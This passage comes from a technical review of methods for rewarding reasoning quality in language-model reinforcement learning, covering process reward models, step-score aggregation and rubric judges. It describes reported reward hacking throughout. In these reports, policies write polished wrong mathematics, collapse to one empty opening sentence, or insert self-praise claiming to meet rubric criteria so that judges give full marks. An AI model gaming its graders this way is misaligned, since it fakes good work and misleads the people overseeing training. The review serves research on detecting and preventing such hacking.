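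A second theorem in the paper states that each small training step improves the policy by at least an amount that grows with the spread of the quality scores. This can't be right either. If every attempt at a question is already correct but the traces differ in quality, the theorem implies an improvement, even though accuracy can't rise above 100%. Partway through, the proof reverses the sign of a difference between the new policy and the old one.

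The experiments are more useful here than the theorems. Zhang and colleagues tried three values of $\alpha$ on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the outcome-only run serves as the $\alpha = 0$ case.

| $\alpha$ | Science and general | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9% | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 31.1% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 30.0% | 45.7% |
| 0.8 | 28.1% | 43.8% |

At 0.8, almost all of the benefit is gone. We would expect this if training improves quality at the expense of accuracy once the reward for quality is large enough, although four runs on one model can't establish the cause. The pattern also resembles the overoptimisation curves, which rise and then fall.

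A small $\alpha$ can have a large effect, for the same reason that a small length penalty can. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so $\alpha$ cancels out when every response in the group is correct. Four correct traces with qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether $\alpha$ is 0.8 or 0.01. On easy questions, the model therefore learns only from the quality score. Some of the benefit probably comes from these questions, since an outcome reward alone gives no training signal on them. They are also where a flaw in the TRM would do the most damage to the reasoning without immediately showing up in accuracy.

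The gate also limits where developers can use the method, because it requires a known $v$. A philosophical argument or a long-term strategy has no $v$, so the policy could raise $t$ with polished traces that lead to bad conclusions. The TRM would be a weak defence against this, since Zhang and colleagues trained it only on traces that had reached the right answer.

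## Training experiments: scoring each step

The Thinking Reward Model gives a whole trace a single score. A *process reward model* scores each step, so training can discourage a bad step without discouraging the good steps around it. This is the most direct way to reward valid reasoning, and researchers have been trying it since 2022.

### Where the labels come from

A process reward model is usually a language model that reads the question and the steps so far, then gives the latest step $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. To train it, developers need many steps with labels $y_i$, which are 1 for good steps and 0 for bad ones. The training loss for a trace of $n$ steps is

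$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big).$$

A good step that gets 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a good step that gets 0.1 adds 2.30.

People can label the steps. A reader looks for the first mistake in the trace, then gives every step before it a 1 and the mistake and every step after it a 0. This is slow and expensive because the reader has to understand the mathematics.

A cheaper method estimates each step's label by having a model finish the solution many times from that step. The label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, so if 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the label is 0.75.

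*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that human labels record whether a step is correct, while estimated labels measure whether it tends to lead to the right answer. An invalid step like crossing out the sixes in 16/64 can therefore get a high estimate, and a correct first step in a very hard proof can get an estimate near 0 because the model can't finish the proof. Some newer process reward models predict both kinds of label.

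### From step scores to one number

To compare whole traces, we have to combine the step scores. Here are three invented traces of four steps each, with four ways of doing so:

| Trace | Step scores | Last step | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 3.05 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 2.80 |
| C | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

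Each of these rules ranks the traces in a different order. Trace A, which has a very bad third step, ranks first under two of the rules and last under the other two.

The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last score is the natural choice, since trace A may have recovered from its bad step. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. Taking the minimum scores a trace by its worst step.

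By default, reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the step scores, so adding mediocre steps can raise a trace's total. A trace of eight steps, each scoring 0.5, gets 4.0 and beats all three traces in the table. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that avoids this, in which the reward for each step is the logarithm of its probability of being correct. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and they are never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. But this reward favours traces with fewer steps that could be wrong.

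### Two early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with outcome labels on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Annotators marked the first step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. After cleaning, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained one scorer on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right. Each system then wrote 96 solutions per question, and a scorer helped choose one.

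| How the policy was trained | Scorer that chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On outcomes, without human solutions | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| To imitate human solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| To imitate human solutions | Step | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then the outcome scorer | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then the step scorer | Step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

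Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low rate of faulty steps requires feedback on the process or a scorer that emulates it. But they count imitating human solutions as feedback on the process, and most of the improvement comes with imitation. The step labels made little measurable difference. The 3.5% figure, for example, could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one or both annotators had to find a fault. The step scorer also started as a copy of the outcome scorer because there were too few labels to train it from scratch.

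The outcome scorer behaved much like a step scorer. According to a short version of *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The team suspects that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer.

These experiments trained a policy on step scores, but only lightly. At each step the policy proposed 96 next steps, and the algorithm kept the one with the highest score. The team then fine-tuned the policy on the finished solutions and repeated the whole process for at most five rounds.

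Step labels soon had a much clearer success. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, the set of competition questions. They mostly showed their labellers wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly, because these reveal the most about its mistakes. In a smaller experiment, labelling solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as much data as this strategy.

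They then had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Choosing the solution with the highest step score solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome scorer and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the team also trained small scorers on identical solutions, with the large step scorer providing the labels. Training on step labels again gave better results, at every amount of data. On the easiest problems, the outcome scorer, unlike the step scorer, got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, which suggests that the search was finding wrong solutions that the outcome scorer rated highly.

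How the step scores were combined hardly mattered. The product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%.

Lightman and colleagues argue that supervising the process is inherently safer than supervising outcomes, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their result is about using the score to select solutions. The original model writes every candidate, and choosing the best of 1,860 keeps the KL divergence from that model below about 6.5.

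Their appendix describes a problem that might also arise in training. Labellers called a step "positive" if it was correct and made progress, and "neutral" if it was correct but made none. In an early phase, they built solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable. The best-performing version of the scorer still counted neutral steps as good. This is fine for choosing among finished solutions, but a policy trained on the scores could earn high ones by producing neutral steps without ever finishing a solution.

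### Why DeepSeek-AI gave up on them

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models, which score each reasoning step, among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek reports that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, that automatic labels may not be good enough, and that human labels don't scale. It also writes that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the rest of training.

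DeepSeek-AI still found these models good at choosing among several responses and at guiding a search. It gives no figures for the failed attempts and cautions that they don't prove the approach can't work. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the paper it cites as evidence, by Gao and colleagues, is about reward models that predict people's preferences between whole answers. DeepSeek-AI was wary of those models too, and in the last stage of training R1 it used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer might have led to reward hacking.

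Liu and colleagues, whose survey now includes work from 2026, find that step scorers usually beat outcome scorers at selecting solutions, but that it is unclear whether they are also better for reinforcement learning. They leave open whether the problem is fundamental or due to poor implementation. Researchers who train on step scores often combine them with a check of the final answer.

### Testing the scorers with edited traces

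In *Reward Under Attack*, the most detailed study of how process reward models fail, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open models from two developers. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

They first had GPT-4o edit existing traces in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording or the order within a step, and a good scorer should ignore them. The other four damaged the reasoning or its connection to the question, and should lower the score a lot. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter version of each scorer.

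| Edit | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Make wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Make shorter | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Wording barely affected the scores, which is encouraging because other reward models often favour long answers. The scorers caught errors unevenly. The Skywork scorer's score hardly changed in response to false assumptions. The Qwen scorer gave many of them the maximum penalty but missed others completely. If its score always either fell by 1 or stayed the same, an average change of −0.78 would mean it missed about one in five.

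The paper's text and summary table contradict each other on how the two scorers respond when a trace answers a different question from the one given. According to the text, the Skywork scorer reliably penalises the mismatch, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while the Qwen scorer mostly fails to detect it. In the table, however, the Qwen scorer has the larger average drop. The Skywork scorer's average there is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its drops could be as large as 0.8. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so this test can't show which scorer is better at detecting the mismatch.

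Some of the edits are also debatable tests of logic. In the paper's example of a false assumption, the edited step adds an assumption that two numbers are above 20 but leaves the calculation unchanged. A lenient human marker might not take off many marks for that either.

Tiwari and colleagues also used an automated search to find strings of text that raise the score of a flawed trace. The search worked very well on a small Skywork scorer, only slightly on the larger Skywork scorer, and not at all on the Qwen scorer.

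### Training on step scores alone

They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, using GRPO with the step scorer as the only reward.

With the small Skywork scorer, the policy learned to write elaborate but incorrect mathematics that earned high rewards. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3–4%, or about one problem out of 30.

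With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy's entire response to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, they had the trained policy's traces rephrased without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 AIME, which they had kept out of training, the average scores were:

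- 0.246 for the original policy
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's traces after rephrasing

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 0.169 of the gain, or 43%, depended on wording.

The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy stayed close to zero, so most of it must have come from wrong content that the scorer rated highly, not from better reasoning. The 43% is also somewhat uncertain, because the comparison doesn't account for how much rephrasing would have lowered the original policy's scores.

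In the earlier test, rephrasing changed the score by only about 0.02. That test used a larger Skywork scorer, which may explain some of the difference. It also used ordinary traces, whereas training pushes a policy towards any unusual wording that the scorer overrates. A policy can therefore learn to exploit style even if its scorer passed a test of sensitivity to style.

### Why the resistant scorer failed

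The search for score-raising text fooled every scorer except Qwen's, but training on Qwen's worked worst. Taking the minimum of the step scores explains both results.

Suppose a trace has step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Its minimum is 0.2, and adding a perfect sentence doesn't change that. Added text can raise the minimum only by raising the score of the bad step, and the search found no text that did this reliably. But the search had to keep the flawed trace, while a policy in training can leave it out. If the policy writes only a harmless opening sentence, the minimum is close to 1.

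GRPO will quickly push a weak policy towards shorter attempts, because they are less likely to contain an error that the scorer catches. If each step has a 20% chance of containing such an error, a ten-step solution gets through only 11% of the time, while a single step gets through 80% of the time. Once every attempt in a group is the same sentence, all the advantages are zero and nothing moves the policy back towards solving problems.

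### How much these runs prove

The policy could hardly solve AIME problems before training, so we can learn little from the flat accuracy alone. When DeepSeek-AI trained models with 7 and 16 billion parameters on outcome rewards early in its R1 project, they made no meaningful progress on AIME either, although a later 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on the 2024 problems. A run with an outcome reward would have shown how much this policy could improve, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report one. A stronger policy would also produce some correct solutions that score well, so training would be less likely to push it towards writing an empty sentence.

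The runs show that the scores became worthless, because a sound scorer would have kept giving low scores to a policy that got nearly everything wrong, however weak that policy was.

The other limitation is that the reward did not depend on the answer. With even a modest reward for correct answers, the opening sentence would no longer have been the best possible response. So the experiment is strong evidence against training on these step scores alone, but much weaker evidence against combining them with an outcome reward. Liu and colleagues describe a separate experiment in mathematics, called PAPO, in which training on step scores alone also led to reward hacking and collapse.

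### Training the scorer against an adversary

One approach is to train a scorer to be harder to fool. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two 8-billion-parameter models, a generator and a scorer, against each other. The generator is trained to corrupt a correct step from a reference solution so that the scorer still accepts it. It gets a reward of 1 if the scorer accepts a wrong step, 0 if the scorer rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The scorer gets 1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. A program determines whether a step is actually correct by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with the reference.

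The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about dice, it miscounted the odd faces early in training, and later it took a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one. Half of the scorer's training examples were correct steps, and half were corrupted steps from current and earlier generators, so that it would still catch the older kinds of error.

The team then used the scorer as a reward to train Gemma-3-12B. The table gives accuracy on three of their tests and the average over all five.

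| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 46.4% |
| Outcome | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary step scorer | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 52.5% |
| Adversarially trained step scorer | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% | 56.9% |

This is the best evidence here that training on step scores can work. Even the ordinary step scorer did better than outcome rewards. One likely reason is that the policy already solved 77% of MATH500 problems, so it wrote many good steps for the scorer to reinforce.

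The paper's headline gain of 3.4 points comes from using the scorer to guide solutions, without training the policy. Some of the averages in the table reporting that gain don't match their rows, and averaging the rows directly gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The paper also gives a proof that the two models converge quickly to an equilibrium. The proof assumes that if each player's payoff is well behaved in its own strategy, then the game as a whole is too. That is true when one player's gain is the other's loss, but not in general for games like this one.

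The more important question is whether the scorer would remain reliable if a policy trained against it for much longer. Juneja and colleagues found that it often accepts a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold, such as a test for alternating series used on a series that doesn't alternate. The generator also only corrupts steps from complete solutions. Nothing in that process leads it to produce an empty one, so the scorer isn't trained to mark down the trick that defeated the Qwen scorer.

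### Counting only the worst step

Another reply is that the step scores are fine but should not be added up. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy trained on the sum of its step scores. The scorer happened to give high scores to steps about how to proceed, so the policy learned to write only those steps and never solved the problem.

The proposed remedy is to judge each step by the worst score from that point on:

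$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n).$$

Suppose a trace has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. If each step is credited with the sum of the scores from that step onward, the steps get 2.6, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.7, so the first step gets the most credit largely because more steps follow it. If each step is credited with the minimum instead, they get 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, and extra steps no longer add credit. In the paper's example, training with the minimum made every step of a flawed solution less likely, especially the first incorrect step.

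However, Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum with the Qwen scorer, and their policy still collapsed. The minimum stops a policy from padding its traces but not from leaving out the work. The method in *Stop Summation* has some protection against such omissions because, according to Liu and colleagues, it also includes a small share of outcome rewards.

*rePIRL* (2026), which learns its step scorer from expert solutions, uses the average step score instead of the total to limit reward hacking. Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but filler can still raise the score. For example, adding four safe steps that each score 1.0 to trace B in the first table would raise its average from 0.70 to 0.85.

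Another approach rewards the change in score from one step to the next. These rewards add up to the last score minus the first, as in potential-based shaping, so a model earns nothing extra by adding steps with the same score.

### Putting the outcome back

The most common response is to combine step scores with an outcome reward, but simply adding the two is not enough. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on an outcome reward plus a fixed-weight step score. After update 30, the step score kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before committing to a result.

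Lowering the weight of the step score to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agent still reasoned at length and reflected often, even more than with the fixed weight. This suggests using step scores to teach good habits early, then training only on outcomes.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in training a model to write critiques. Part of the reward measured how closely the model's critiques matched those written by people. Late in training, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model was repeating the same critique. The researchers then told the judge model to check for repetition. An earlier version had rewarded the model for the share of the points in the human critiques that it covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark performance got worse. Reasoning-coverage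 training uses much the same reward, so it could fail in the same way.

A gate, like the one in the Thinking Reward Model's training, is stricter because it rewards good steps only when the answer is right. Liu and colleagues report that the results depend on the details. In the PAPO experiments, multiplying the outcome reward by the step score gave only small and inconsistent gains over the outcome reward alone. PAPO keeps the two separate and uses step scores only to compare correct responses with one another. Another method, PROF, uses step scores to choose which attempts to train on, not as a reward. It keeps correct answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones.

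All of these gates discard the step scores when every attempt fails, which is when the scores should help most. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a looser gate early in training and a strict one once the model sometimes succeeds. It also recommends always rewarding progress that a program can verify by checking the state of the task. For example, an agent filling in a web form would earn its reward when the form's contents are right, not for each click.

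Neither kind of check is available for a philosophical argument, but the guide's other suggestion, *on-policy distillation*, needs no answer key. The model being trained writes a trace, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes the probability it would have given each token. The trained model is penalized wherever it gave its chosen token a higher probability than the teacher does. Averaged over many traces, this penalty is the KL divergence between the two models. The method has no separate scorer whose errors the trained model could learn to exploit. But the trained model learns to reason like its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes, so the method can spread good philosophical reasoning only if some model is already capable of it.

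## Training experiments: rubrics graded by a judge model

To produce a *rubric reward*, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria for each question, a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Unlike most of the methods so far, this doesn't need an answer key, so developers can use it for medical advice, research questions and arguments.

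### From criteria to a reward

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, use a typical formula. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $g_j$ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

One of their examples comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics. A user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone wants to fix their posture. Three of the criteria are giving direct instructions on posture and strain (+9), suggesting less texting and more calls (+6), and failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop (−5). If these were the only criteria, a group of four answers might score as follows.

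| Answer | Posture advice (+9) | Suggests calls (+6) | Omits warning (−5) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 0.60 | +0.44 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 0.27 | −0.24 |
| D | No | No | Yes | −0.33 | −1.47 |

An answer that suggested calls but omitted the warning would score 10/15, or 0.67, and beat answer B even though the judge made no mistake. The weights make phone calls worth more than the warning, so a policy trained on this score would learn to prioritize the calls.

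### Grading the written steps

This HealthBench rubric grades only the answer, but in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, with extended thinking turned off. The models wrote numbered steps and then an answer, so the judge read the same reasoning a user would see.

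GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing its own right and wrong solutions to each problem. Each rubric lists steps to take, pitfalls to avoid and sometimes a bonus for an elegant approach. The judge decides which items apply and which step of the solution each one belongs to. The method then compares each step's total score with the totals for the same-numbered step in the other attempts, and adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage. The comparison is rough because step 3 of one solution may serve a different purpose from step 3 of another.

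The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded ten solutions ten times each, and its verdicts on the rubric items agreed 98.3% of the time. Two of the researchers graded 664 items and agreed with the judge on 89.3% of them. The judge therefore adds little random noise. But it would probably repeat most of the verdicts the researchers disagreed with, and a policy can learn to exploit repeatable errors much more easily than random ones.

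Solutions with correct answers included 74% of the recommended steps, compared with 25% for those with wrong answers. The correlation between this share and correctness was 0.62, partly because the rubrics can contain the answer. In one of the paper's samples, the last recommended step is to state that the expression equals 10, which is the correct answer.

The training gains don't depend on that correlation. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

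| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Outcome only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Outcome and a rubric score per step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The step scores still helped when the judge model had only 4 billion parameters. With that judge, the 8B model averaged 71.0%.

The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. Xie and colleagues had another judge check every step of one attempt at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. All 14 of the step-trained model's right answers had only correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 for the model trained on one rubric score per solution. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Their table shows that the original model also had no faulty steps in its 4 right answers, although they describe the step-trained model as the only one with none.

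They blame the single rubric score for endless self-correction, which they count as reward hacking. The model trained on that score looped in 48% of its solutions, compared with 27% for the model trained on step scores. But the original model looped even more often, in 57% of its solutions. Self-correction phrases did increase, from 0.9 per solution to 25.4. However, the comparison includes no model trained on outcomes alone, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to recheck its work without any rubric, so the rubric may not have caused the increase.

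The paper also argues that no solution can raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the method keeps rubric scores out of the average outcome reward. This doesn't follow, because the method still adds the rubric score to each step's advantage. With eight attempts, one step that fools the judge can gain up to 2.65 in advantage, while a wrong answer loses only about 1 if half the attempts are right.

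### Confidence, relevance and coherence

*From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also scores the reasoning trace, but on three fixed dimensions instead of separate criteria for each question. Its Dimension-level Reward Model works without an answer key.

- *Confidence* is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its trace, plus the total log-probability of the tokens in its answer.
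- *Relevance* comes from a smaller model that checks whether the trace follows from the question, fits any supplied documents and supports the answer.
- *Coherence* is the score that an existing reward model with 70 billion parameters gives to the trace as a piece of writing.

They tested the scores by using them to select reasoning traces on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the better response. The table shows how often the selected trace led to the right answer.

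| Model | Random choice | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 63.5% | 63.1% | 66.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 83.2% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.7% |

The researchers conclude that the dimensions capture complementary aspects of reasoning, but coherence alone did as well as the weighted sum, and selecting for confidence lowered accuracy. The coherence scorer is also a large model built to recognise good responses, which is the same skill these questions test. It may have given higher scores to traces that favoured the right response, regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

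Each model wrote 20 responses per question and was then trained to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. This worked better than training on random pairs of right and wrong answers, even though the score never used the answer key. The Llama model reportedly gained 8.8 points on competition mathematics and 7.1 on predicting what code does. This supports the idea that scores without an answer key can improve reasoning. But each model learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it had no chance to search for new ways to raise its score.

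### When five ratings are really one

Scoring several dimensions helps only if the judge can tell them apart. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to rate the quality of reasoning traces but did not train on the ratings. Adding typos and stray spaces to the questions lowered the ratings, and higher ratings correlated with more accurate answers. The ratings are therefore informative, but a judge that formed only a general impression of each trace could produce the same pattern.

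If a judge rates traces on five qualities and every pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.9, one common factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92%, of the variation. Averaging the five ratings then barely reduces the noise, and a confident tone that improves the judge's general impression will raise all five. Researchers could test for this by damaging one quality at a time, for instance by inserting a false step into a clear trace, and checking whether only the matching rating falls.

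### When everything gets full marks

A judge can also be too generous to be useful in GRPO. If it gives every trace in a group 9 out of 10, all the advantages are zero and the score has no effect on training. The measured examples come from judges grading answers rather than traces. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, the judge eventually gave full marks to all eight responses in 41.2% of groups.

When nearly all the responses in a group get the maximum score, GRPO magnifies tiny differences, as it does with small length penalties, so one doubtful verdict from the judge can determine what the model learns from that question. For example, if seven responses score 1.00 and one scores 0.97 because the judge marked a minor criterion as unmet, the seven get an advantage of +0.38 and the last gets −2.65, the same as if it had scored zero.

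### Paying for reasoning that helps another model

Han and colleagues try to avoid relying on how good a trace looks. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train a planner to write reasoning, and a second model, the executor, uses it to produce the answer or program. The executor never changes during training. If $q$ is a quality score for the trace between 0 and 1, the reward is

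$$r = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,q\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_0).$$

Here $v$ is the result of checking the executor's output, $\hat{p}$ is how often the executor succeeds with the trace, and $\hat{p}_0$ is how often it succeeds without it. If the executor succeeds on 3 of 8 attempts without the trace and 7 of 8 with it, a trace with a quality of 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Even a high-quality trace earns no bonus if it doesn't change the executor's success rate.

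The quality score comes from a reward model trained on 6,000 groups of traces. Each group has one good trace and several copies with deliberate errors, such as an arithmetic slip or a missing case. A judge model graded every trace against a rubric.

In tests with the same kind of executor, all three planners did better when trained with this reward than when trained on the executor's success alone. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

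| Planner | Code, success only | Code, full reward | Mathematics, success only | Mathematics, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

The gains are modest but consistent. They don't by themselves show whether the quality score or the measured help to the executor contributed more. When a trace hurts the executor, the bracket in the formula is negative, so a *lower* quality score oddly gives a higher reward. Measuring whether the executor succeeded still requires tests or known answers. For philosophy, another judge would have to decide whether the executor had argued well, which brings back the original problem of judging reasoning.

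### Quality, bias and noise

The remaining experiments grade answers, not separate reasoning traces. Their main lessons should also apply to traces, because GRPO reinforces whatever text raises the score, wherever it appears. The reported rates may differ, though, because a sentence such as "I have checked this carefully" looks out of place in medical advice but normal in a trace, where a judge might find it harder to discount.

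Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in average $B$ while average $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. If $B$ were the same for every response, GRPO would subtract it along with the group's mean. Only a bias that favours some responses over others gives the policy something to exploit.

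Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ or $B$ directly, so the researchers added a bias of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, blessings and self-praise. They tested each feature on instruction-following and on health questions, and the policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs.

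| Task | Bonus for | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature appeared more often in good responses (above 1) or bad ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps. In both tasks, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good responses. This makes sense, because training on real quality then makes the feature more common even before the policy exploits it. But there are only six runs, and a bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most real biases.

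On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The researchers also built an agent to find when hacking began from the training logs. It had access to the questions, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not to which part of the score came from the bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and narrowed down when this began. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

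### Answers that grade themselves

In *OPD Before RL*, self-praise appeared without a bonus for it. The researchers prepared one version of a model for rubric training by having it imitate answers from a teacher that had seen the rubric, and another by on-policy distillation from such a teacher. They then trained both versions on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the imitation-trained model's responses. For a question that required a derivation in statistical physics, the model wrote that its response was at least 7,000 words long and covered the full derivation, then added "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. The other model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

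The team had the same judge grade the flagged responses again, with instructions to give no credit for empty claims and to quote evidence for each criterion. The average score over all the imitation-trained model's responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Also checking that the quoted evidence existed and had real content lowered the average only slightly, to 0.404. So the judge could spot most of the empty claims when instructed not to credit them.

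The other model's average hardly changed, going from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and the rest kept their old scores. The small change therefore does not prove that stricter grading leaves the scores of honest answers alone. The paper's main comparison is fairer because GPT-4o-mini graded every response strictly. In that comparison, the distilled model's lead on science questions was much smaller, at 0.829 to 0.815 for students with 7 billion parameters and 0.735 to 0.682 for those with 3 billion.

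Patching the judge against one trick may just lead the policy to learn another. In a second imitation run, the team stopped telling the teacher to maximise its score. The policy learned to write instructions for an answer, such as "Provide a quantitative example", without giving the example. Strict grading lowered that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

### When the rubric is wrong

In those cases the judge misapplied a reasonable rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rubrics themselves were sound. Its 169 tasks push the model toward a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, and each comes with a certificate listing what an honest answer may and may not claim.

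One task requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents describe no prevention trials and give no percentage. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while one that correctly said the evidence gave no figure scored 36.

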